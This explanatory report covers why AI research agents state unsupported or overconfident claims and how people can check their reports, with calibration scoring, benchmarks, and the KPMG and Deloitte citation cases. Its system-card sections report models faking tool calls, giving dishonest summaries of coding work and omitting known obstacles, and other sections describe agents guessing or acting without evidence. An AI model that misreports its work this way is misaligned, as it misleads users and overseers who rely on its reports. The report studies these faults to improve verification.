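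Developers can also train agents to state their confidence more accurately. One method, which *DualStake* (2026) adapts to research agents, uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an agent is right 60% of the time and always claims 90% confidence, its average score is

> 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.33

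Claiming 60% would give the agent an average score of 0.24, the lowest it can get. Lower scores are better, so the agent does best by stating its true chance of being right.

*DualStake* trains the agent to give separate figures for its confidence in the evidence and in the answer. This would be useful for Northfield, where an agent could have good evidence that residents complained but poor grounds for concluding there was no permit.

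Another approach is to ask a question several times, or in several ways, and treat agreement among the answers as a sign of confidence. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) reviews studies in which this method improved calibration, and combines it with others in its own research agent. As with groups of agents, though, agreement means little when the agent reads the same pages on every run.

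### Why guessing can pay

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, explain confident errors in two stages. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns patterns from a huge collection of text. They prove that a well-trained model would produce some false statements even if that text contained no errors.

The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible errors, and the model's own probabilities decide which to accept. Leaving out some correction terms, the result is

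> share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it misclassifies

Models have trouble telling correct birthdays from incorrect ones because no pattern links a person to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. A permit's issue date is just as arbitrary and may appear in the data once or not at all.

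In the second stage, training turns this model into a useful assistant. Developers could teach it to say "I don't know", but most tests give that answer no credit. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a model with a probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero.

A penalty for wrong answers, like the one in *EchoSpec*'s reward, lowers the expected score for answering. The table shows this score with and without a penalty.

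| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence threshold, *t*, and deduct *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a mistake. Answering then pays only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. (For 75% the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

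A review of ten popular benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but possibly less than it would give an otherwise fair answer with invented facts.

*EchoSpec* provides some experimental support, since its agents largely stopped abstaining after training with a reward that gave no credit for it. OpenAI's 2025 research agent was also trained on tasks with known answers, and another model graded its responses. It would have had the same incentive to guess unless the grader gave some credit for admitting uncertainty.

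### Objections to the incentive argument

Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces errors by letting a research agent look up answers instead of guessing, but they argue that the incentive to guess returns whenever a search fails to settle the question. For example, if an agent can't open the state register to check a date, a test that gives credit only for right answers would still reward it for guessing.

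A research report also differs from an exam question because it contains many statements, and a grader can reward careful wording. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies this by counting a response with one falsehood the same as a response with ten. But a more detailed marking scheme doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to guess. If a report earns a point for the correct permit date and loses nothing for a wrong one, the agent maximizes its expected score by always including a date.

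The results of *EchoSpec* suggest that penalties might make agents too cautious. To avoid this, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the question, so that the same model can guess freely when mistakes are minor and abstain when they are serious. A user could then ask for a best guess about Northfield in conversation and require 90% confidence for a legal filing. This works only if the agent estimates its own chances well. If it believes it is 95% likely to be right but is right only half the time, it will keep answering at a penalty of 9 and lose an average of four points per question.

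Overconfidence also has causes that a fairer benchmark wouldn't directly fix. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about guessing but adds that training on human preferences can reward a confident answer whether or not it is correct. It also argues that models have no mechanism for separating what they don't know from what is inherently ambiguous.

The weakest part of Kalai and colleagues' case is their claim that *only* a change to the scoring of the main benchmarks can solve the problem. *EchoSpec* restored much of the lost abstention by changing its own training reward, and any developer could do the same. Kalai and colleagues could reply that a model trained this way would look worse on the leaderboards that influence customers. That makes honest abstention less commercially attractive, but developers can still train for it.

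### What agents do when a record is missing

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested whether agents gather the necessary evidence before they take consequential actions, such as issuing a refund. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 invented cases in areas including legal work, healthcare and research assistance. They ran five models, each in two harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). A program compared the log of each run with a list of the facts the agent had to establish before acting.

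In 86 of the cases, the agent only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, and the ten combinations were right 78% to 98% of the time. When agents had to collect the evidence and then take one action, success rates were between 31% and 61%. The two tasks used different cases, but the gap remained when three combinations tried both tasks on the same cases. They scored at least 95% on judgement and at most 52% on collecting the evidence and acting.

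The agents failed mostly at investigating. Among the runs in which an agent attempted that single action, 37% to 67% of agents acted before they had all the evidence. When they had all of it, agents in nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time.

The researchers then made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of these cases and tested three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash. The agents were much less likely to act without the record, but they still did so in about half the cases. In 65 of the 66 runs in which they acted, they also queried the tool that should have supplied the record. Those queries may have been for something else or may have come after the action, so they don't prove that the agents knowingly ignored the missing record.

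Lin and colleagues also varied what the agents were told. The table gives the number of cases, out of 43, in which each agent acted without the record.

| Condition | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record unavailable | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Same, with a warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Same, with the relevant tool responses collected for the agent | 18 | 14 | 13 |
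| Same, with a claim by the requester that the record had passed a check | 6 | 10 | 6 |

Surprisingly, the requester's assurance in the last row made agents *less* likely to act. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents respond more to a requester's conflicting claim than to absent evidence alone. Perhaps an assurance that the agent can't confirm draws attention to the missing evidence, but the experiment did not test why the assurance had this effect. The general warning had no clear effect.

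An agent that holds back may not have understood the problem, and Lin and colleagues don't count every such case as a correct refusal. Writing a report is also different from issuing a refund. But the pattern resembles over-closure, in which an agent also goes ahead without the decisive record.

Letting agents look up the missing facts seems to help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EpiSEM-Bench*, tested ten models whose ordinary tools hid facts such as a payment limit, but gave them a separate audit tool that returned all the hidden facts. Each task had one version in which the action was permitted and one in which it was forbidden, so an agent couldn't succeed by always refusing. All ten models took fewer forbidden actions when they had the audit tool, but some often failed to use it, and some obtained the facts and still chose the wrong action.

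### Developers' own honesty tests

AI companies publish system cards, which are reports on the tests they run before releasing a model. Some of these tests are relevant to the three faults, but the companies design, run and report most of those tests themselves.

OpenAI's 2025 system card for its research agent reports that the agent invented less than earlier models on PersonQA, a test based on facts about people. The test also counted some correct answers as inventions because its answer key was out of date. For example, the agent might list more children of a well-known person than the key did. An agent that finds a new permit amendment could be marked wrong for the same reason.

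Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview relate more closely to the third fault. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the results, reports that earlier models often produced fake tool calls and results, as if they had run a command or queried a database. Mythos Preview instead said it lacked the tool and suggested an alternative.

| Test of Claude models | Best earlier model | Mythos Preview |
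|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a tool that the task needs | 61.8% | 84.8% |
| The request refers to material that is missing | 80.8% | 93.8% |
| The question contains a false premise | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| The model is under pressure to be dishonest | 95.4% | 95.4% |

Higher scores are better. The first row is the most relevant to an agent that can't open a register. It shows a large improvement, but the failure rate is still about 15%. The third row would cover a question such as "When did the state revoke Northfield's permit?" if the state had never revoked it.

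Anthropic also checked whether models summarised their programming work honestly. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries were dishonest, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The gap suggests that training can greatly reduce false accounts of completed work, at least in programming.

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra includes two tests, "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool", in its section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. The second seems closer to research, because an agent whose search fails must either admit it or write as though the search had worked. Futurum Group, an analyst firm, says in its review of the release, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra fabricated completed work far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gives no figure.

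The next release was worse in this respect. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, published on 17 November 2026, includes a test named "Blocker Deception". The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, repeats a headline from The New Stack, a technology news site, that the new Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but notes that the headline doesn't identify the comparison model.

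A report can mislead readers by leaving out an obstacle the agent met, even if every sentence is true. An agent that searched one year's records before the site blocked it might accurately write, "I searched the state's permit records and found no permit for Northfield." A test for this has to compare the report with the agent's log as well as look for false sentences.

Anthropic had teams of specialists use Claude Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific tasks, and concluded that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" (quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The model overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work and cited literature that was only superficially relevant.

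None of these results measures how often a research agent claims to have checked an official record that it never opened. The programming tests come closest, but a developer can rerun code to see whether it works, and web research often can't be checked that way. If an agent says it searched a register under the names of all Northfield's subsidiaries, only a record of those searches can show whether it did.

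## Checking a report before relying on it

In 2025, two of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms published reports with invented or altered references, and outsiders found the errors. Nobody has established that either firm used a research agent, so the cases are better evidence of how checking fails than of how often research agents make such errors.

### The KPMG and Deloitte reports

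KPMG's October 2025 report *Total Experience* described companies around the world that were supposedly using AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text and faulty references, later examined the report's 45 citations. GPTZero reported in *Chasing the Hallucinations* that five pointed accurately to real sources, 28 had altered titles or other invented details, and 12 were too vague to match to a source.

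GPTZero also judged whether the sources supported KPMG's claims. Of the 33 sources it could identify, 12 fully supported the claim, 7 partly supported it and 14 did not support it. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 altered ones. KPMG seems to have cited a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway company as evidence that the company used AI agents to recommend trips, but the release doesn't mention AI.

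GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but the companies in the case studies also disputed KPMG's account. International Accounting Bulletin reports that the bank UBS told the *Financial Times* that the claims about it were "factually incorrect", Swiss Federal Railways called KPMG's description of it "not accurate", and Transport for London said the description of it was "misleading". The *Financial Times* also verified the inaccuracies, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI*.

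KPMG removed the report and began its own investigation. A spokesperson said the firm expects its staff to use "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources", according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*. Staff who followed this rule should have caught the errors. GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for case studies and copied the results without checking them, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* records the same suspicion. The spokesperson's statement doesn't name a tool, so a research agent is a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

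By the time KPMG withdrew the report, trade publications and a Czech newspaper had covered it, so its claims already appeared on other sites. GPTZero also found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it.

Deloitte's case is better documented. The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm in December 2024 to review the system behind its rules for welfare recipients, including the software that automates penalties. In August 2025 a journalist told the department that the review cited two books whose supposed author said they did not exist. The review also gave the wrong title for a real article, among other errors.

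The department later released its letters to and from Deloitte. They show that Deloitte had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte confirmed that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. The department had approved AI tools for analysing computer code, but it complained that Deloitte had not told it AI had caused the faulty citations. The letters don't mention a research agent.

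The department demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11. A spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000, roughly 22% of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

Deloitte wrote in its revised report that the corrections "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations" (Fortune, 2025), and the department agreed that the substance of the review remained. If so, the findings never depended on the corrected references, and a reader who judged the findings by them would have been checking the wrong evidence. The revised report also discloses the use of AI, but according to Deloitte's letter, this disclosure covers only the approved tool used for technical work, not the tools that probably caused the errors.

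### Why a few errors are hard to find

Suppose a report makes 40 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 40 are right is

> 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

On average, two of the claims will be wrong. If a reader checks ten claims chosen at random in a report with two errors, the chance that both errors are among the 30 unchecked claims is

> (30 ÷ 40) × (29 ÷ 39) ≈ 56%

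so a spot check will miss both more often than not. Checking everything helps, but less than one might expect. A checker who examines all 40 claims and catches 80% of the errors raises each claim's chance of being right to 99%, and the chance that the whole report is right to about 67%.

Errors in real reports are rarely independent. An agent that takes six figures from one outdated page will get all six wrong. If errors cluster like this and the average error rate stays the same, more than 13% of reports will have no errors, but the reports that do have errors will have more of them.

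### How well specialists check

A single claim can be difficult to check even for someone who knows the subject. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked PhD-level specialists to check research agents' reports on questions from their own fields, where each had published peer-reviewed work as a first author. The specialists chose the reports they felt most confident about, and they knew that hidden tests would affect their pay.

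The hidden tests were claims whose answers the researchers already knew. They made most of these by putting an error into a genuine sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The others were narrow claims they had confirmed against the cited source. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, despite reporting high confidence in their answers.

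The specialists' low score mainly shows that they accepted many false claims. In the published test set, 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained planted errors, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The score therefore doesn't mean that specialists misjudge 39% of the claims in an ordinary report. Accepting false claims is still a serious weakness, since the purpose of checking is to find them.

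### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues then tested whether specialists would do better judging an agent's arguments than starting from scratch. Their procedure, *audit-then-score*, begins with the specialists' own verdicts and repeats four steps.

1. An agent checks each claim and gives its own verdict.
2. If its verdict differs from the one on record, the agent submits its evidence and reasoning.
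3. A specialist compares the two arguments and changes the record only if the agent's argument is stronger.
4. The researchers score the agent against the revised record.

Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, 85.3% and finally 90.9% over three rounds, each with a more capable agent. The next table shows how specialists responded to the agent's evidence, and its totals match the accuracy in the first round.

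| Specialist's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Share of hidden claims | Specialist's verdict after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 44.8% | Always right |
| Wrong | Right | 28.0% | Right 80% of the time |
| Right | Wrong | 16.1% | Right 83% of the time |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | Never right |

The specialists accepted most of the agent's good corrections and rejected most of its bad ones, so the agent's mistakes did little harm. Part of the improvement might come from a second look at a difficult claim. But when the specialist and the agent were both wrong, nobody corrected the mistake. The same would happen if a reader and a checking agent had both seen only the news stories about Northfield Power.

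Huang and colleagues also built an agent, DeepFact-Eval, that checks claims without a specialist. It reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and asks detailed questions about each one. It also looks beyond the sources the report cites, because a cited source may be outdated, disputed or selectively chosen. Running on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, it agreed with the final record on 83.4% of claims, at a cost of $1.16 per claim. The best of the older fact-checking programs, which compare claims with short excerpts from search results, agreed on 58.5%. Checking ten related claims together cut DeepFact-Eval's cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered its accuracy to 76.3%.

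These scores may overstate DeepFact-Eval's accuracy, because versions of it proposed some of the revisions to the record it was scored against. The researchers acknowledge that the record could come to reflect the tendencies of the agents that help revise it, and they plan further audits by specialists. The reports were also about academic research. DeepFact-Eval finds its documents through Google, so it could miss a permit behind a register's search form, just as the agent that wrote the report does.

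### Linking each claim to its evidence

Much of the work of checking a report is finding the passage behind each claim. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that agents should supply that passage. They call this "claim-level auditability", meaning that every important claim links to the specific evidence for it. An ordinary activity log shows which pages an agent opened, but not which passage led to which sentence.

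They propose four measures of how easily a reader can audit a report:

- provenance coverage, or how many of the claims have links to evidence
- provenance soundness, or whether that evidence supports them
- contradiction transparency, or whether the report discloses evidence that conflicts
- audit effort, or how much work it takes to check a claim.

In a report on Northfield, the issue date would link to the line of the permit where it appears, and the record would mark the two news stories as conflicting evidence. A reader could then check the date in a minute instead of searching a ninety-page document.

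Rasheed and colleagues add that a second agent reviewing the draft often shares the writer's evidence, so it can check only whether the report matches that evidence. Their example is from The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers. Its task was to reduce the computing needed to train a model while keeping the model accurate. The new method increased both accuracy and the amount of computing needed, but the paper still claimed better efficiency. A reviewer that compared the paper's results with its methods would find nothing wrong unless it also checked them against the original aim. Similarly, a reviewer might confirm that Northfield has a permit today and overlook that the user asked about 1 June.

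*From Fluent to Verifiable* is a position paper. It makes a case for audit trails without establishing how many errors they would prevent.

### Teaching an agent to cite only what it has read

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) improved an agent by repeatedly rewriting its instructions. One agent does the task, and another grades it using both the answer and the record of the work. After each round, a third agent studies the results and revises the instructions of either the grader or the agent doing the task, but not both, so that the researchers can tell which change made a difference. The underlying language models stay the same.

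One of their tests, Finance Agent Benchmark, has 126 questions that require web research and an answer with citations. Starting from empty instructions, the process produced a detailed manual for the research agent. Several of its rules address problems that lead to unverified claims:

- List every figure the answer needs before searching, and keep going until each one has a source or a genuine search for it has failed.
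- Record each figure exactly as it appears on a page, along with the source, and write the answer from this record.
- Never cite a page that failed to load or that appeared only in search results.
- Never claim a check that did not take place, and avoid general assurances such as "all figures are confirmed".
- Call a figure corroborated only if at least two pages that the agent has read contain it.

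With the new instructions, the agent's average score rose from 92.8% to 96.5%. Two existing methods that improved only the research agent's instructions reached 94.0% and 94.4%. When shown two answers of different quality, the grader agreed with the benchmark's own evaluation 75.0% of the time, up from 67.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The improved grader still often preferred the worse answer, although the researchers had chosen pairs in which the worse answer looked better.

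The score combines seven aspects of quality, so it doesn't show how much the citation rules contributed or whether the agent made fewer false claims to have checked something. Language models did all the judging, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

Some of the learned advice would also need changing for regulatory work. The manual suggests looking for a company's press release because filings on the American securities regulator's site often arrive as unreadable code. That is reasonable for a revenue figure, which the release usually repeats, but a press release about a permit may leave out the permit's conditions. The grader's instructions are more lenient than the agent's. If an answer cites the correct official filing but the agent's files don't contain the filing's text, the grader treats this as a minor gap, provided the figures are plausible and consistent. An answer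 with a guessed permit date could meet these criteria.

### Blocking conclusions that lack evidence

An agent can ignore its instructions. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, therefore put the decision about what an agent may report into a separate program. Before the research begins, someone writes down one or more *evidence routes* for each conclusion. A route is a list of conditions that would together justify the conclusion. The program records the result of every check and applies a simple rule:

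> the agent may report *c* only if every condition on some route to *c*, or to a stronger conclusion, has been established

The routes to "Northfield held an air permit for the turbines before 1 June" could be these:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The permit covers the turbines | The permit covers the turbines |
| Date | The agency issued it before 1 June, and it was still in force | The agency issued it before 1 June, and it was still in force |
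| Holder | The permit names Northfield | The permit names another company, and a filing shows that Northfield owns that company |

If the permit doesn't name Northfield, Route A fails. The program does not yet accept the conclusion and directs the agent to the company filing, which could complete Route B. If the agent stops early, the program can run some of the remaining checks itself.

Khosravi and Huo tested PRIME on 480 tasks built from public records of software flaws, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. The main tests used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. The score in the table rewards the strongest conclusion that the records support. The highest possible score was 59.2.

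| Setup | Tasks with an unsupported conclusion | Score for supported conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 13.0% | 17.9 |
| Agent that sees the routes and its own check results | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| PRIME, refusing unsupported conclusions | 0.0% | 30.1 |
| PRIME, also directing the agent to useful checks | 0.0% | 45.5 |
| PRIME, also running the remaining checks | 0.0% | 59.2 |

Showing the agent the requirements made it answer more often and draw more conclusions, both supported and unsupported. In 67 cases it reported a conclusion even though its own record showed a failed check on every route to that conclusion. Refusal alone stopped this but lowered the score, because the agent often settled for a weak conclusion when another check could have justified a stronger one.

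The zeros are less impressive than they look because the rules PRIME enforced also determined the right answers, and a program read the necessary facts directly from structured records. When a language model had to judge written text instead, PRIME reported unsupported conclusions on 4.6% of tasks, compared with 4.2% for an agent without the restriction. Requiring a second judgement that agreed with the first reduced PRIME's rate to 0.8%. Reading a permit is closer to these text tasks. If the model wrongly judged that the permit covers the turbines, PRIME would record that as an established fact.

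#### A test on clinical trial rules

Khosravi and Huo also applied PRIME to a real regulation, the American rules on publishing clinical trial results. A language model read the regulation and wrote routes to three conclusions: that a trial must report its results, that the results are due, and that they were late. Agents then examined 600 entries in the official trial register, and the researchers compared the agents' conclusions with those of an independent tracker that uses the same register.

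PRIME reached a conclusion for 92.5% of the entries, and for 3.2% of all entries its conclusion was stronger than the tracker's. Most of these errors came from the rules. In a larger run on 1,999 entries, with a fixed order of checks and no agent, 55 of the 70 unsupported conclusions involved trials whose sponsors had filed a certificate that can extend the deadline. The routes the model had written left out those extensions, so PRIME could call a trial late even after completing every check on its list.

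In this test, an agent that was given the same rules but was free to report anything drew no unsupported conclusions, because it was cautious. It scored 31.2 for supported conclusions, compared with 47.7 for PRIME. The regulatory test is therefore evidence that PRIME can reach stronger conclusions, but not that it makes fewer mistakes. Disagreeing with the tracker also doesn't prove a legal error, because the tracker is not a court.

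### Errors that pass these checks

In the most serious error in the Northfield case, the agent quotes a news story accurately but does not read the permit. The table compares this error with a date that the agent made up.

| Check | Made-up issue date | Accurate quotation from a mistaken news story | Permit that the agent never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link-checking tool | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
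| Comparison with the cited page | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| New search by a checking agent | Probably catches it | Catches it if the search finds the permit | Catches it if the search finds the permit |
| DUET's rules, if the agent follows them | Prevent it | Make the agent name the story as its source | Make the agent keep looking, then admit what it could not confirm |
| PRIME | Blocks it | Blocks it if the routes require official records | Blocks a "no" if the routes cover every register and name |

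An audit trail makes it quicker to compare a claim with the page it cites. But a trail that leads to the news story would look complete, and it could reveal the conflict only if the agent had also found the permit. Defences against misleading documents can make an agent more suspicious of the story, but the agent would still need to find the permit.

PRIME comes closest to solving the problem because its routes can require a particular kind of record, but the person who writes the routes has to know which kind to require. If that person thinks only of a state register search for "Northfield", PRIME will approve "no permit" with a full record of completed checks.

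### Checking the Northfield answer

A person can do this part of the work before reading the agent's report, or give the same steps to the agent as instructions.

The first step is to name the record that decides the question. In this case, that is an air permit that covers the turbines and was in force before 1 June 2026. If another company holds the permit, a second record must connect that company to Northfield. Writing this down first makes it harder to accept a news story as a substitute.

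**2. List the registers and the names.** The registers are those of the state, local and federal agencies that issue air permits. The names are Northfield and the subsidiaries in its annual filing, including Larkspur. The list should also include the plant's name, its address and any former owners. The address is especially useful because it stays the same whichever company applied for the permit.

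**3. Log every search and its outcome.** The log should separate an empty result from a failed search, as the rules for reporting absence require. It might look like this:

| Register | Search term | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| State | "Northfield" | No entries |
| Local | "Northfield" | The page did not load |
| State | "Larkspur Generation" | One air permit |
| State | The plant's address | The same permit |

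The third search found a permit to examine, so the failure of the local register no longer matters much. If the state searches had found nothing, the checker would have had to return to the local register before answering "no".

**4. The checker opens the permit**, because a search result may show the date of application instead of the date of issue. The checker needs to confirm the holder, the equipment and the date in the permit, and then look for amendments or a revocation before 1 June. If the scan is blurred, the register's entry or the agency's covering letter may show the date more clearly.

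**5. Recording the passage and the date.** The notes should include the permit number, page, exact words about the turbines, date of issue and the date the checker read the passage. A saved copy protects against later changes to the register. For Northfield, the notes should also include the line of the annual filing that names Larkspur as a subsidiary.

**6. Word the answer to match the notes.** A bad final sentence would be:

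> Public records confirm that Northfield had no air permit for its turbines before 1 June 2026.

The only search behind it was for "Northfield" in one register. "Public records confirm" claims a much wider search, and the sentence doesn't name a register that the reader could try. A good final sentence would be:

> Northfield's wholly owned subsidiary Larkspur Generation LLC held an air permit for the turbines from 14 April 2026, according to the permit in the state register.

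The good sentence names the permit holder because a reader who searched the register for "Northfield" would find nothing, and a true answer such as "Yes, Northfield had a permit" could then look false.

### Whether checking is worth the time

Evans objects that an agent saves no time if the user has to check every number, and this objection is strongest for long reports. Building the *DeepFact* test set took more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, checking a 40-claim report would take about 17 hours, while an agent can write one in under half an hour. The *DeepFact* work was slow because the claims were technical and the specialists audited many of them more than once, whereas reading a date from an open permit takes far less time.

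An automated checker such as DeepFact-Eval can reduce the work. Its published results imply that it flags about 75% of unsupported claims and 12% of supported ones. In a report with 38 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones, it would flag about six claims on average, of which one or two would be unsupported. The user would pay about $46 and examine six claims instead of 40. But there would still be a 44% chance that the checker missed at least one unsupported claim, assuming it catches or misses each one independently.

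For a regulatory question, it is usually better to check the claims that decide the answer first, because errors in the report's background section may be embarrassing but won't change the answer. The Northfield answer depends on four claims: the permit's holder, its date, the equipment it covers and the ownership of Larkspur. If each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is about 81%, which is much better than 13% for the whole report but still too low for a legal filing. A person can check all four in two documents.

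The time an agent saves then depends on what its report includes. Finding Larkspur's name and the right register may take a person hours, but confirming them takes minutes if the report gives the permit number and the supporting passage. If the report gives only a conclusion and a link to the agency's home page, the user has to redo most of the research.

A "no" answer is harder to check than a "yes", because the user has to repeat the agent's searches or trust its log of them. If a wrong "no" could lead to an accusation or a lawsuit, asking the agencies directly may be easier than checking the report.
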